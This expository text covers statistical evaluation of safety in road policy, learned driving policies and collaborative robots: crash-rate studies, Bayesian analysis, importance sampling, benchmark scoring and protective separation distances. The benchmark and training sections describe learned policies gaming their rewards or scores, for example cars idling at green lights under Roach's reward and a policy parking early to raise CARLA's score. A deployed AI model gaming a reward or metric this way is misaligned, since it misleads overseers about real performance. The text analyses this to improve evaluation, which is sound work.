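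Larger studies reported clear increases. Compton and Milton report that *Adoption of right turn on red* compared six states that changed their laws with three that did not, and found that right-turning crashes at traffic lights rose 21% more in the states that changed. Joksch (1982), in *Right-Turn-on-Red and Accidents*, analysed the same data in finer detail and reduced the figure to 14%. Zador's 1984 review, *Right-Turn-on-Red Laws and Motor Vehicle Crashes*, estimated that where the turn was allowed, right-turning crashes rose by about 23% overall, 60% for those involving pedestrians and 100% for those involving cyclists.

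*The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents* (Preusser, Leaf and colleagues, 1981) analysed more than 120,000 pedestrian and 60,000 bicycle accident records. At traffic lights, crashes between right-turning vehicles and pedestrians rose by 43% to 107%, depending on the place, and those with cyclists rose by 72% to 123%. The increases began when each law allowing right turns on red took effect, on three different dates, and crashes involving other manoeuvres at traffic lights showed no comparable rise. Police reports suggested that drivers looked left for a gap in traffic and pulled out into someone coming from their right, as happened with 67% of the pedestrians and 75% of the cyclists.

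In *The harm done by tests of significance* (2004), Ezra Hauer, a road-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, used the episode as an example of the error of concluding that a rule has no effect because a small study did not detect one. He compared testing each study separately, as if nothing were known beforehand, to firing lead shot at a battleship.

To see how the error arises, suppose each of twenty studies counts 30 right-turning crashes before the change and 36 after it, over equal periods. That is a 20% increase with a p-value of 0.46, so each study alone reports no significant change. Together, the studies count 600 crashes before and 720 after, and the p-value is about 0.001. A reader who only counted significant results would find none, even though every study recorded the same increase.

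Later work found that allowing right turns on red had only a small effect on overall safety. Compton and Milton examined crash records from four states, mostly for 1989 to 1992. Crashes during these turns made up 0.05% of all crashes and 0.4% of crashes at traffic lights. Nationwide, at most 84 fatal crashes a year could have involved a right turn on red, and the real number was probably much lower.

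These figures are compatible with the earlier increases, because a large percentage rise in a rare kind of crash adds few crashes overall. In the three states that Preusser and colleagues compared, right-turning crashes at traffic lights rose from 1.47% to 2.28% of all pedestrian accidents. Compton and Milton also say they could not measure how many crashes the rule was causing by then, because no comparable intersections remained without it.

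The blog post *"Right Turn on Red" is California's gift to the nation* lists later studies that found little or no effect, including one from New York City that found accident rates "not affected". A review by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, concluded that turning right on red was not involved in a significant share of collisions, based on what it called an "admittedly small sample". These findings need the same scrutiny as the Virginia study, because without confidence intervals a reader can't tell whether the studies ruled out a 20% rise or merely failed to detect one.

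The early high estimates are uncertain too. The CMF Clearinghouse's *CMF / CRF Details*, a federal record of road-safety estimates, lists a pedestrian figure from Preusser's team as a factor of 1.81, or 81% more crashes. Its standard error of 0.4 gives a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 2.6. The record's adjusted standard error of 0.88 widens the interval to 0.1 to 3.5, which includes a factor of 1, or no effect, though the best estimate is still a large increase. The question remains in dispute. In 2025, Automotive Dive's *Right turns on red puts pedestrians at risk, Mineta study says* reported on a new study that again cited the 60% and 100% figures from 1984.

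### What a null result is good for

A non-significant difference can still rule out large harms. If the two policies in the music experiment crashed equally often, at 10%, the data make it very unlikely that the music signal raised the crash rate to 15% or more. For a research prototype, that may be enough to go ahead with a larger experiment.

The result is also more useful when other researchers can add to it. In *Reflections on methods of statistical inference*, Hauer (1983) argued that knowledge about transport safety builds up gradually from small, noisy studies, and called the universal use of significance tests a "self-inflicted learning disability". He recommended methods that use small amounts of evidence, including plain estimates and Bayesian statistics. Pooling ten experiments the size of Liebman and Stone's would narrow the interval from ±2.6 to ±0.8 points. This requires the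 number of crashes and trials for each policy, ideally for each participant. Researchers also have to publish their null results, because pooling only the striking ones gives a precise but biased answer.

A *Bayesian* analysis starts with a probability for each possible crash rate, the *prior*, and updates it with the data. It gives the probability that the new policy is more dangerous, which a p-value does not. With 106 and 95 crashes and a prior that favours no particular difference, there is about a 21% chance that the music-aware policy crashes more often, and about a 5.5% chance that its crash rate is more than one percentage point higher.

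The answer depends on the prior, especially when data are scarce. Someone who expected a bolder policy to crash two percentage points more often, with a standard deviation of two points, would get 44% and 14% from the same crashes. Stating the prior at least lets readers see why the answers differ.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious Bayesian method for automated vehicles. They argue that engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, and that filling the gaps with a convenient curve can make the results dangerously optimistic. Instead of a complete prior, engineers state the lowest failure rate that is physically possible and how confident they are, before road testing, that the vehicle meets a strict safety goal. They base this confidence on evidence such as checks of the vehicle's backup systems. The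 method then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit these statements.

Their formula can be applied to a goal of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate, with a target a hundred times lower. Engineers who start out 90% confident that they have met the target need about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure of meeting the human rate. If they start at 50%, they need 273 million miles, almost the same as under the rule of three, and at 10% they need 477 million. Prior evidence can therefore reduce the driving needed by about three quarters, but only if the 90% confidence is well founded.

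### Simulating rare crashes

Simulated runs take little effort, but measuring a low crash rate still requires many of them. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, estimating its crash rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, or about 960,000 runs. *Rare-event simulation* reduces this number by making dangerous situations more frequent and then correcting the estimated crash rate for the change.

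Suppose another driver fails to yield in one trial in 1,000, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those trials and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one in 10,000. A simulator can make the other driver fail to yield in half of all trials, which is 500 times as often as in reality, so each simulated crash counts as 1/500, or 0.002, of a crash. In 1,920 runs, about 96 end in a crash, and the estimated rate is 96 × 0.002 / 1,920, or one in 10,000. This method, known as *importance sampling*, needs over 99% fewer runs here than ordinary sampling would need for a similarly precise estimate.

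Testing in selected difficult scenarios works only if the engineers know which situations are dangerous and how often they occur. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure probability per scenario as an average over all scenarios, each weighted by how often it occurs in real driving. A test that counts failures without these weights can find many faults without measuring the crash rate. The paper cites a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of faults were so rare that each would cause a failure once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing such faults barely improves safety, whereas ordinary driving tends to expose the faults that cause failures most often. In the paper's models, neither selected scenarios nor ordinary driving is always the better test.

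Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including Bayesian statistics, simulated driving and stopping rules that allow an early decision. They judged that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Simulated driving scored well for its measurable effect on the distance required but poorly for readiness, and it requires knowledge of how the system works internally.

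One highly rated method is to measure a more frequent event that comes before the harm, instead of the harm itself. If one unnecessary braking in a hundred leads to a rear-end collision, the acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is a hundred times the acceptable collision rate, so engineers can test for it over a hundredth of the distance. But the ratio may be different for the vehicle being tested, for example if it brakes harder than the vehicles used to estimate the ratio.

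Importance sampling is just as sensitive to its inputs. If real drivers fail to yield twice as often as the simulator assumes, the policy's true crash rate in the example is two in 10,000, and more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

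## Simulation studies and benchmark scores

Simulators can run the thousands of trials that experiments with people lack. Several studies of learned driving policies use simulators to report time or speed alongside collisions. Driving benchmarks combine progress and collisions in a single score, which a policy can sometimes raise by driving recklessly or by parking partway along the route.

### Ten thousand crossings

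In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) compared a hand-written rule with two learned policies in simulated traffic. Knox and colleagues later analysed this study's reward function. Like the threshold rule that Bouton and colleagues tested, the hand-written rule set a minimum *time to collision*, the number of seconds until an approaching vehicle would arrive if it kept its current speed. One learned policy, Time-to-Go, chose only when to start and could not stop afterwards. The other, the sequential policy, could speed up, slow down or hold its speed all the way across.

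Each policy drove 10,000 trials in each of five scenarios, starting from rest with a 20-second limit. Isele and colleagues list successes and collisions, so the remaining trials must have been time-outs.

| Scenario | Policy | Collisions | Time-outs | Mean time of successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | Rule | 0% | 0.09% | 6.19 s |
| Straight across | Time-to-Go | 0.01% | 0.21% | 4.63 s |
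| Straight across | Sequential | 0.14% | 0.10% | 4.40 s |
| Six lanes, dense traffic | Rule | 0% | 60.80% | 12.55 s |
| Six lanes, dense traffic | Time-to-Go | 0.84% | 0.70% | 7.94 s |
| Six lanes, dense traffic | Sequential | 1.37% | 15.66% | 9.94 s |

When going straight across, both learned policies were more than 1.5 seconds faster than the rule but succeeded slightly less often. Their success rates alone don't show the difference in safety between them, because collisions and time-outs both count as failures. Time-to-Go had one collision and 21 time-outs (22 failures), while the sequential policy had 14 collisions and 10 time-outs (24 failures).

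On the six-lane road, the rule waited so long that it ran out of time in 61% of trials. Time-to-Go got across in 98% of trials and was faster, but it had 84 collisions and the rule had none. The published times understate how much faster Time-to-Go was because they leave out the rule's time-outs. If every failed trial counts as 20 seconds, the means are 17.1 seconds for the rule and 8.1 for Time-to-Go, a saving of 9.0 seconds instead of 4.6.

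That saving outweighs the collisions only if each collision counts as less than about 1,070 seconds, or 18 minutes. The training reward used a penalty of 220 seconds per collision, so the learned policy did well by that measure. With the 72,000-second penalty in Pathare and colleagues' truck reward, the rule would score much better than the learned policy.

A policy that is faster but collides more often might be no different from the old rule with a smaller safety margin. To check this, Isele and colleagues varied the rule's threshold and plotted its crossing time against its collision rate. In every scenario they plotted, the rule collided more often than the learned policy when it was set to cross as quickly. They left the six-lane road off the graph because its scale was different, but report similar results there.

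The researchers attribute the gain to prediction. The learned policies often set off while other cars were still in the intersection, correctly predicting that the far lanes would be clear by the time their own car reached them. The rule-based policy waited until the whole road was clear. This is good evidence that the learned policies were more than just bolder, although only the rule-based policy avoided collisions in every scenario.

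The rule's perfect record also needs some care, because Isele and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that produced no collisions in each scenario. If they chose it on the same trials they reported, the zeros partly result from that choice, and the rule of three can't be used to put the true collision rate below 0.03%. In the four easier scenarios together, Time-to-Go had seven collisions in 40,000 trials and the rule had none. If the two were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time.

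Braking by other cars may also have kept the collision rates down. According to Isele and colleagues, the learned policies could anticipate whether oncoming cars had time to brake, and one policy aimed to pass very close behind a moving car. Yet other cars did not consistently brake for longer with Time-to-Go than with the rule. They braked for longer on right turns (0.45 seconds against 0.31) and on the six-lane road, but for slightly less time in the other three scenarios.

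In a further experiment, obstacles hid part of the road and the other cars could not slow down. The most successful learned policy, which could creep forward before going, collided in 3.7% to 7.1% of trials. A version of the rule that also crept forward had no collisions but took roughly twice as long. Traffic was also twice as dense as before, so the lack of braking probably only partly explains the higher collision rates.

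### Overtaking on a freeway

In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) measured speed instead of completion time. Their simulated car had a target speed of 21 m/s on a three-lane freeway with slower and faster traffic. Once a second, it could change lanes, speed up, slow down or continue unchanged. They compared the learned policy with the standard controller of SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, in 100 one-minute runs for each of four conditions.

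| Slow cars' target speed | Other drivers | SUMO controller | Learned policy | Learned policy with safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | Perfect | 20.22 m/s, 0 collisions | 20.71 m/s, 2 collisions | 20.62 m/s, 0 collisions |
| 18 m/s | Imperfect | 19.57 m/s, 0 collisions | 20.09 m/s, 3 collisions | 20.08 m/s, 0 collisions |
| 16 m/s | Perfect | 18.41 m/s, 0 collisions | 20.04 m/s, 2 collisions | 19.87 m/s, 0 collisions |
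| 16 m/s | Imperfect | 17.67 m/s, 0 collisions | 19.87 m/s, 4 collisions | 19.81 m/s, 0 collisions |

The learned policy was faster than SUMO's controller in every condition, but it crashed in 11 of 400 runs. Makantasis and colleagues then added safety rules that make the car brake as hard as it can if it is closing too quickly on the vehicle ahead, and that prevent it from moving in front of a faster vehicle in another lane. With these rules, the policy had no collisions in 400 runs and kept between 82% and 98% of its speed advantage, so most of the gain did not depend on the behaviour that caused the crashes.

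The drop from 11 collisions to none is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). But 100 runs without a crash only show that the crash rate is below about 3%, so the runs from any single condition are too few to establish an improvement over the earlier 2% to 4%. All 400 runs together lower that upper limit to 0.75%. Because the car covers about 1.2 km per run, this would still allow a crash every 160 km. Further tests with sensor errors, trucks, motorcycles and rain also produced no collisions.

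The safety rules are based on the assumption that vehicles on a freeway don't stop suddenly, so the tests provide little evidence about what happens when a driver brakes to a halt in the fast lane.

The training reward helps explain why the policy needed these rules. It counted being dangerously close to another vehicle as a collision, and subtracted at least 21 points for each second of it. It also subtracted 12.5 points for each second spent at 16 m/s. The policy could therefore lose as few points for a second of collision as for 1.7 seconds behind a slow car at that speed.

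An earlier, shorter version of the study, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), also counts lane changes. The learned policy made about 1.9 per run, while SUMO's controller made between 0.3 and 1.0. The difference was largest when the slow cars drove at 16 m/s, which is also when the learned policy gained the most speed. So its extra speed came largely from overtaking, and each overtake is another chance to misjudge the gap between cars.

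In a simpler simulator, where the other cars never changed lane or speed, Makantasis and colleagues also calculated the best possible driving with every car's future position known in advance. A car driven this way held its target speed for 72% to 87% of the time and had no collisions in 400 runs. The learned policy held it for 56% to 73% of the time and had two collisions, both in the densest traffic. With good enough prediction, a car could have been both faster and safer than the learned policy.

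### Switching between timid and aggressive driving

Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, tested five scenarios, including a car ahead that stops suddenly, an oncoming car that cuts into the lane, and a left turn in which a truck hides the oncoming traffic. Their method, H-ReIL, first trains two driving modes by imitation. The aggressive mode drives fast and often collides, while the timid mode slows down at the slightest risk. A second policy, trained on rewards, then decides every few moments which mode to use. It receives a small penalty for each time step and a very large one for a collision.

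In tests with the CARLA simulator, H-ReIL was faster than the timid mode and collided about as often. A car that switched between the two modes at random took about as long as H-ReIL but collided more often. Slower driving overall therefore can't explain H-ReIL's lower collision rate, which probably came from using each mode at the right moment.

The samples were small, however. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials per policy and scenario, and calculated the collision rate only from the difficult half. A policy with no collisions in 50 trials could still have a true collision rate as high as 6%. Cao and colleagues also chose the weights on time and collisions so that the second policy couldn't settle on one mode, which favours a method that switches between modes.

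They used 500 runs of one scenario, a crossing where a building hides the other car, to plot the share of trials in which the car arrived safely within a given time limit. This graph includes crashed trials without assigning them a time. In the earlier example, a careful policy and its rival both complete 80 easy trials in 10 seconds each, but the rival crashes in 10 of the 20 hard ones. With a limit anywhere from 10 seconds to just under 20, both policies score 80%. At 20 seconds, the careful policy reaches 100% and its rival 90%, so the rival is never ahead on this graph.

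If one policy's curve is never below another's, it safely completes at least as many trials within any time limit, and nobody has to decide how many seconds a crash is worth. Curves can cross, as they did for Cao and colleagues. The aggressive mode completed more trials at short time limits, but its curve then levelled off because its crashed trials never arrived. Choosing between policies whose curves cross requires either deciding how many seconds a crash is worth or setting a fixed deadline. The graph also doesn't distinguish a crash from a car that never moved, so it needs the collision rate beside it.

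When a single policy imitated both modes, its trials fell into two groups. One group took 20 to 22 seconds and crashed more often, and the other took 25 to 28 seconds and crashed less often, so the policy's average time would have described neither group. Cao and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned a mild form of each mode, but not when to use each one.

### Learning to drive fast with fewer crashes

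In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a real one-tenth-scale car to drive quickly around an outdoor figure-eight course. With their method, the car's final lap time was 5.2 seconds, and it had two failures, such as crashes or rollovers, during training. With an earlier method, its final lap time was 5.9 seconds, and it had four failures. Six failures in total are too few to show which method is safer.

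Simulated driving provides stronger evidence. Over five training runs on flat ground, RACER averaged 69 rollovers per run and a final speed of 6.8 m/s, compared with 287 rollovers and 5.9 m/s for the standard method. On bumpy ground it averaged 100 rollovers instead of 363 and was again slightly faster. These rollovers all happened during training, so they show that the car learned with less damage, but they don't measure the crash rate of the finished policy at its final speed.

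RACER makes the car more cautious where its predictions are uncertain. Several neural networks each predict how likely each possible future reward is. The method pools these predictions and rates an action by its *conditional value at risk*, which is the average of its worst outcomes (for instance, the worst 10%).

Suppose five networks predict the reward for a fast turn. Four predict a reward of 10 with certainty, and the fifth predicts a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of a rollover, with a reward of 0. Their pooled predictions give a 10% chance of a rollover. The mean reward is 9, so a car that maximised the mean would probably take the turn. The average over the worst 10% of outcomes is 0, so RACER would avoid it. If further driving showed the turn to be safe, the fifth network's prediction would move towards the others, and RACER could take the turn.

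RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the networks' predictions for higher speeds become more certain. When Stachowicz and Levine removed the special treatment of uncertainty, rollovers on flat ground rose from 69 to 122 and the final speed fell to 6.1 m/s. Without the adjustable speed limit, the final speed hardly changed but rollovers rose to 108.

The simulated car was also faster with moderate caution than with none, and only extreme caution slowed it down much. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that frequent failures interfere with what the networks learn about ordinary driving. Avoiding crashes and gaining speed therefore need not conflict, at least during learning.

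### One score for progress and collisions

Benchmarks let researchers test different policies on the same routes and rank them by an overall score. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tests its learned policy on two benchmarks, one that uses the CARLA simulator and one that uses nuPlan, which builds its scenarios from recordings of real traffic.

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. A car can therefore sometimes score higher by stopping early. Suppose a car collides after every 2 km of a 10 km route, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. The table gives its score if it parks just before the next collision, assuming the benchmark doesn't penalise parking.

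| Car parks after | Route completed | Collisions so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 20% | 0 | 20.0 |
| 4 km | 40% | 1 | **24.0** |
| 6 km | 60% | 2 | 21.6 |
| 8 km | 80% | 3 | 17.3 |
| 10 km | 100% | 4 | 13.0 |

A car that parks after 4 km scores almost twice as much as one that finishes. Driving from 2 km to 4 km doubles the route completed, which more than offsets the penalty for a collision, but driving from 4 km to 6 km increases it by only half, which isn't enough to offset another. Long routes and frequent collisions increase the advantage of stopping early. The CARLA routes that Jaeger and colleagues used are only 1 to 2 km long, so a fairly safe policy has little to gain by doing so.

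Each nuPlan scenario lasts 15 seconds and receives a score from 0 to 100, which is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, compliance with the speed limit and comfort. A collision or another serious violation reduces the score to zero.

A faster policy can outscore a safer one under this formula. Suppose progress makes up a third of the average and both policies get full marks for everything else. The slow policy makes 80% of the possible progress, so it scores 93.3 in a scenario without a collision. With collisions in 1% of scenarios, its overall score is 92.4. The fast policy makes full progress but collides in 5% of scenarios, and it scores 95.0. At these weights, three more percentage points of progress raise the score about as much as avoiding a collision in one scenario out of a hundred.

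The published results were similar. Jaeger and colleagues tested several planners in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios in which the other cars reacted to the planner's car. Higher scores are better in every column, and a collision score of 100 means no collisions.

| Planner | Type | Progress | Collision score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Imitates human driving | 77.2 | 95.2 | 76.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitates human driving | 85.9 | 93.1 | 82.7 |
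| CaRL | Learns from rewards | 91.3 | 97.1 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 90.3 | 97.9 | 92.1 |

Diffusion Planner made more progress than PlanTF and scored 6.6 points higher overall, but its collision score was 2.1 points lower. If each point represents collisions in 1% of the scenarios, Diffusion Planner had about 23 more collisions than PlanTF. The overall scores alone do not show that the higher-scoring planner crashed more often.

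CaRL made more progress than either of these planners and had fewer collisions, so recklessness doesn't explain its lead over them. It made slightly more progress than PDM-Closed, but had slightly more collisions and scored lower.

### How CaRL learned

CaRL's training reward consists almost entirely of progress along the route. At each time step, the car earns

reward = percentage of the route completed in that step × soft penalties − T

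The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for infractions such as speeding. A collision ends the trial and sets T to 1 point, so a car that crashes loses all the progress it could still have made, plus 1 point. That is 51 points halfway along the route, but only 3 points with 2% of the route left.

A collision lowers CARLA's driving score by the same proportion wherever on the route it happens. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a drive without infractions earns the most under both the training reward and the score. But the two can rank imperfect policies differently, because the reward penalises a crash near the destination very little.

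They chose such a simple reward after seeing how cars exploited a more complicated one. The reward function of an earlier learned planner, Roach, rewarded the car at every moment for driving at the desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Some cars learned to stay put when the light turned green, because it would soon be red again and they would get more reward by standing still. Many eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights.

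On the CARLA routes, CaRL collided with vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach and completed slightly more of each route (82% against 77%). CaRL drove 31% faster than PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner (16.4 km/h against 12.5), but collided with vehicles twice as often. It also completed less of each route than PDM-Lite (82% against 100%) and had a lower driving score (64 against 73).

Dividing each planner's average score by its average route completion gives a rough penalty factor of 0.78 for CaRL and 0.73 for PDM-Lite, where a lower factor means heavier penalties. PDM-Lite therefore seems to lead because it completes more of its routes. It had fewer collisions than CaRL, but its overall penalty was heavier by this estimate, probably partly because CARLA also records an infraction when a car drives too slowly, and PDM-Lite had 4.5 times as many of these.

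CaRL's higher collision rate is not clear evidence of recklessness, either. In one of its two main types of failure, a car hit it from behind after another car had run a red light, which CARLA counts as CaRL's fault. PDM-Lite also had an unrealistic advantage, because it had advance information about which dangerous situations were coming and special rules for some of them.

Mapping the trade-off between safety and efficiency would avoid some of the problems of a single score, but the measures used can also favour risk. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* rates individual moments of real automated driving for safety, efficiency and interaction. Only 43 moments (0.23%) were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other moment did better on one rating without doing worse on another. Half of the efficiency rating depends on the distance to the vehicle ahead, with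 shorter distances rated as more efficient. A car that follows too closely can therefore gain in efficiency, although its safety rating should fall. The ratings also don't measure actual crash rates, because the safety rating is a surrogate based on how close and how fast other road users are.

### What simulated traffic can and can't settle

Simulation works well for comparing policies in the same traffic. Researchers can change one setting and keep the rest fixed, which is how Isele and colleagues traced the whole curve for their hand-written rule.

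The results depend heavily on how the simulated drivers react. Jaeger and colleagues also replayed the human drives recorded in nuPlan. These drives had a collision score of 98.8 when all the other cars followed their recorded paths too, but only 85.6 when the other cars reacted according to a standard formula. The human drivers' paths were the same in both tests, so a replayed car could not adjust to the other cars' new movements as its driver would have done. The additional collisions therefore do not measure how safely these people drove.

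The choice of traffic also affected how much progress the planners made. When reacting traffic replaced recorded traffic, PlanTF's progress score fell from 90.7 to 77.2 and CaRL's from 94.4 to 91.3, so CaRL's lead grew from under 4 points to 14. Neither kind of traffic shows what real people would do. Recorded cars can't brake for a reckless policy, so they may exaggerate its crash rate, while simulated drivers who always brake in time would understate it.

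A simulator also usually has the exact position of every vehicle, and CaRL received this information directly. A real car has to estimate it from its sensors. In the shorter version of their study, Makantasis and colleagues added errors of 10% to the measured positions of other cars. In the densest traffic, the learned policy had four collisions in 100 runs with the errors and two without them. These numbers are too small to show how much the errors matter, but tests with perfect information leave out any crashes that such errors cause.

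Policies can also do badly in situations that were not in their training. In a separate test by Isele and colleagues, a policy trained on right turns succeeded in 99.0% of right turns but only 70.1% of left turns across two lanes. CaRL was trained in the same simulated towns and on the same seven types of dangerous situation as the CARLA test used, so its low collision rate there may not carry over to other hazards.

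Researchers can make known hazards more common in simulation. In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) filled a simulated highway with drivers who tried to follow at a gap of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds (9 to 15 m at 30 m/s). They then used importance sampling to convert the crash rate in this aggressive traffic into an estimate for natural driving. This method works only for dangers that the simulator can produce. If no simulated truck loses its load, the estimate will omit crashes caused by fallen loads, however many runs the researchers add.

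## Experiments with robots that share space with people

Experiments with physical robots avoid unrealistic simulated reactions because the people are real. But they usually have dozens of trials per policy instead of thousands, and the robots very rarely hit anyone. Researchers therefore often report completion time alongside the distance between robot and person instead of a crash rate.

### Wrapping gifts beside a robot

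Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, asked people to wrap gifts across a table from HERB, a two-armed robot. The person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes, and the robot stamped each box with a marker. They could take the boxes in any order, but the robot's hand got in the way if both worked on the same box. Each person did the task once with each of three methods:

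- *Fixed*: the robot stamped the boxes in a random order without monitoring the person.
- *Predict-then-act*: the robot estimated which box the person was going for and waited until it was 50% confident. It then chose another box and stamped it, whatever the person did next.
- *Tracking*: the robot kept updating its estimate, moved towards boxes the person probably wouldn't choose, and changed course if the person did.

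The team recruited 28 participants and excluded two who did not follow the instructions. It left five more out of the distance measurements because the camera lost track of them. The team counted a "collision" whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's, even if the two did not touch.

| Method | Robot's mean time | Mean time until both finished | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
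| Fixed | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 |
| Predict-then-act | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 |
| Tracking | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 |

The robot finished soonest and had the most collisions when it ignored the person. If the fixed and tracking methods were equally prone to collisions, a split of 12 to 0 would occur only about once in 2,000 experiments. Still, no collisions in 26 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 11%.

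The fixed robot finished 18.2 seconds before the tracking one, but the whole task ended only 7.3 seconds sooner because people were often still tying ribbons after the robot had stopped. The fixed robot also had 46 more collisions per hundred trials. It is therefore better only if one collision is considered less bad than about 16 seconds of delay, which might be reasonable for a near touch but not for a blow to the hand.

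Part of the time difference comes from the motion planner rather than from monitoring the person. The two faster methods used a more highly optimised planner, and Javdani and colleagues expect a more efficient version of the tracking method to work faster.

They also measured *human idle time*, defined as the time a person's hands were still while the robot was working. This measure shows whether a robot saves time by making people wait, which the driving experiment with music did not answer. Human idle time averaged 1.62 seconds with the fixed method and 0.46 with the tracking method (p = 0.048). This reduction was small compared with the 7.3 seconds that tracking added to the task, and people's own completion times did not differ significantly between the methods.

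### A longer path that saves time

A robot that plans its movements around people need not slow the work down. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) compared such a robot with one that always took the shortest path. With the human-aware robot, people finished the task 5.57% faster, and the distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater. Human idle time fell by 2.96% and robot idle time by 17.3%, while person and robot spent 19.9% more time moving simultaneously. People also said they felt safer and more comfortable.

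A path around someone's arm is longer than a straight line, but a robot that takes it is less likely to have to wait for the arm to move. The large drop in robot idle time fits this explanation. Recklessness doesn't fit the results, because a robot that saved time by taking more risk would presumably have come closer to people.

The time saving was modest, about 3.3 seconds on a one-minute task. The shortest-path robot was also a weak baseline, because it ignored the person when choosing its path. A robot already tuned to balance speed and distance would leave less room to improve both.

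### Speed and separation monitoring

Industrial robots often work near people without predicting what they will do. In *speed and separation monitoring*, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops early enough to come to rest before the person can reach it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the minimum distance as

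protective distance = v × t + h × (t + v / a) + v² / (2a) + C

Here v is the robot's speed, t the reaction time of the safety system, a the robot's braking rate and h the person's walking speed. The terms containing only v, t and a add up to the stopping distance, as for a car. The term with h is the distance the person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes. C allows for measurement error and for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them.

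If the sensors can't measure the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 m/s at separations above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s closer in, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. The table applies the formula to a robot that reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s², with C at 0.25 m. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used these settings in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*.

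| Robot's speed | Robot's travel before braking | Robot's travel while braking | Person's walk | C | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.01 m | 0.40 m | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.05 m | 0.56 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.88 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |

The person's walking accounts for the largest part of the distance at every speed. If the person were known to be standing still, the robot could work at 1 m/s from 0.60 m away instead of 1.48 m.

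An accurate protective distance requires accurate stopping data. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a protective distance of 0.236 m for a robot arm moving at 5 m/s, before allowing for the sensor. It assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels 5 cm while doing so. Steady braking from 5 m/s in that time would take 25 cm, which would raise the protective distance to about 0.44 m.

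As *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) explains, designers typically divide the space around the robot into three zones. In the factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the zones work as follows:

1. Outside the warning field, the robot moves at full speed.
2. Inside the warning field, its speed falls in a straight line as the person gets closer. With field boundaries at 1.5 m and 2.5 m, a person 2 m away halves the speed.
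3. Inside the protective field, the robot stops, and it restarts after the person has left.

These requirements used to come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that supplemented ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated the specification's content, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The revision also defines safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. Manufacturers of robots without these functions must supply stopping data measured at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach.

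### Slowing early or stopping often

Suppose someone walks past a robot and spends 3 seconds inside its protective field. If the robot stops for those 3 seconds and needs 2 more to restart and regain speed, it loses 5 seconds. If it instead drops to half speed for 6 seconds as the person approaches, it loses only 3. A slower robot also needs a shorter protective distance, so the person may pass without triggering a stop. Slowing early loses more time than stopping if the robot has to spend more than 10 seconds at half speed to avoid each stop.

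In many factories the field has a fixed size, which engineers choose when they install the robot. A larger field lets the robot run faster without braking harder, but people who are merely passing by trigger more stops.

Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked around two working production cells over several shifts. They replayed these paths against each possible field, counted the stops it would have caused, and recommended the field that minimised

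cost per stop × rate of stops + cost of reduced speed

A safety engineer then had to approve the new field. In one cell, the recommended distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. The shorter distance would avoid stops, but with the braking values in the table above, it would also lower the robot's top permitted speed by about a fifth, from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s.

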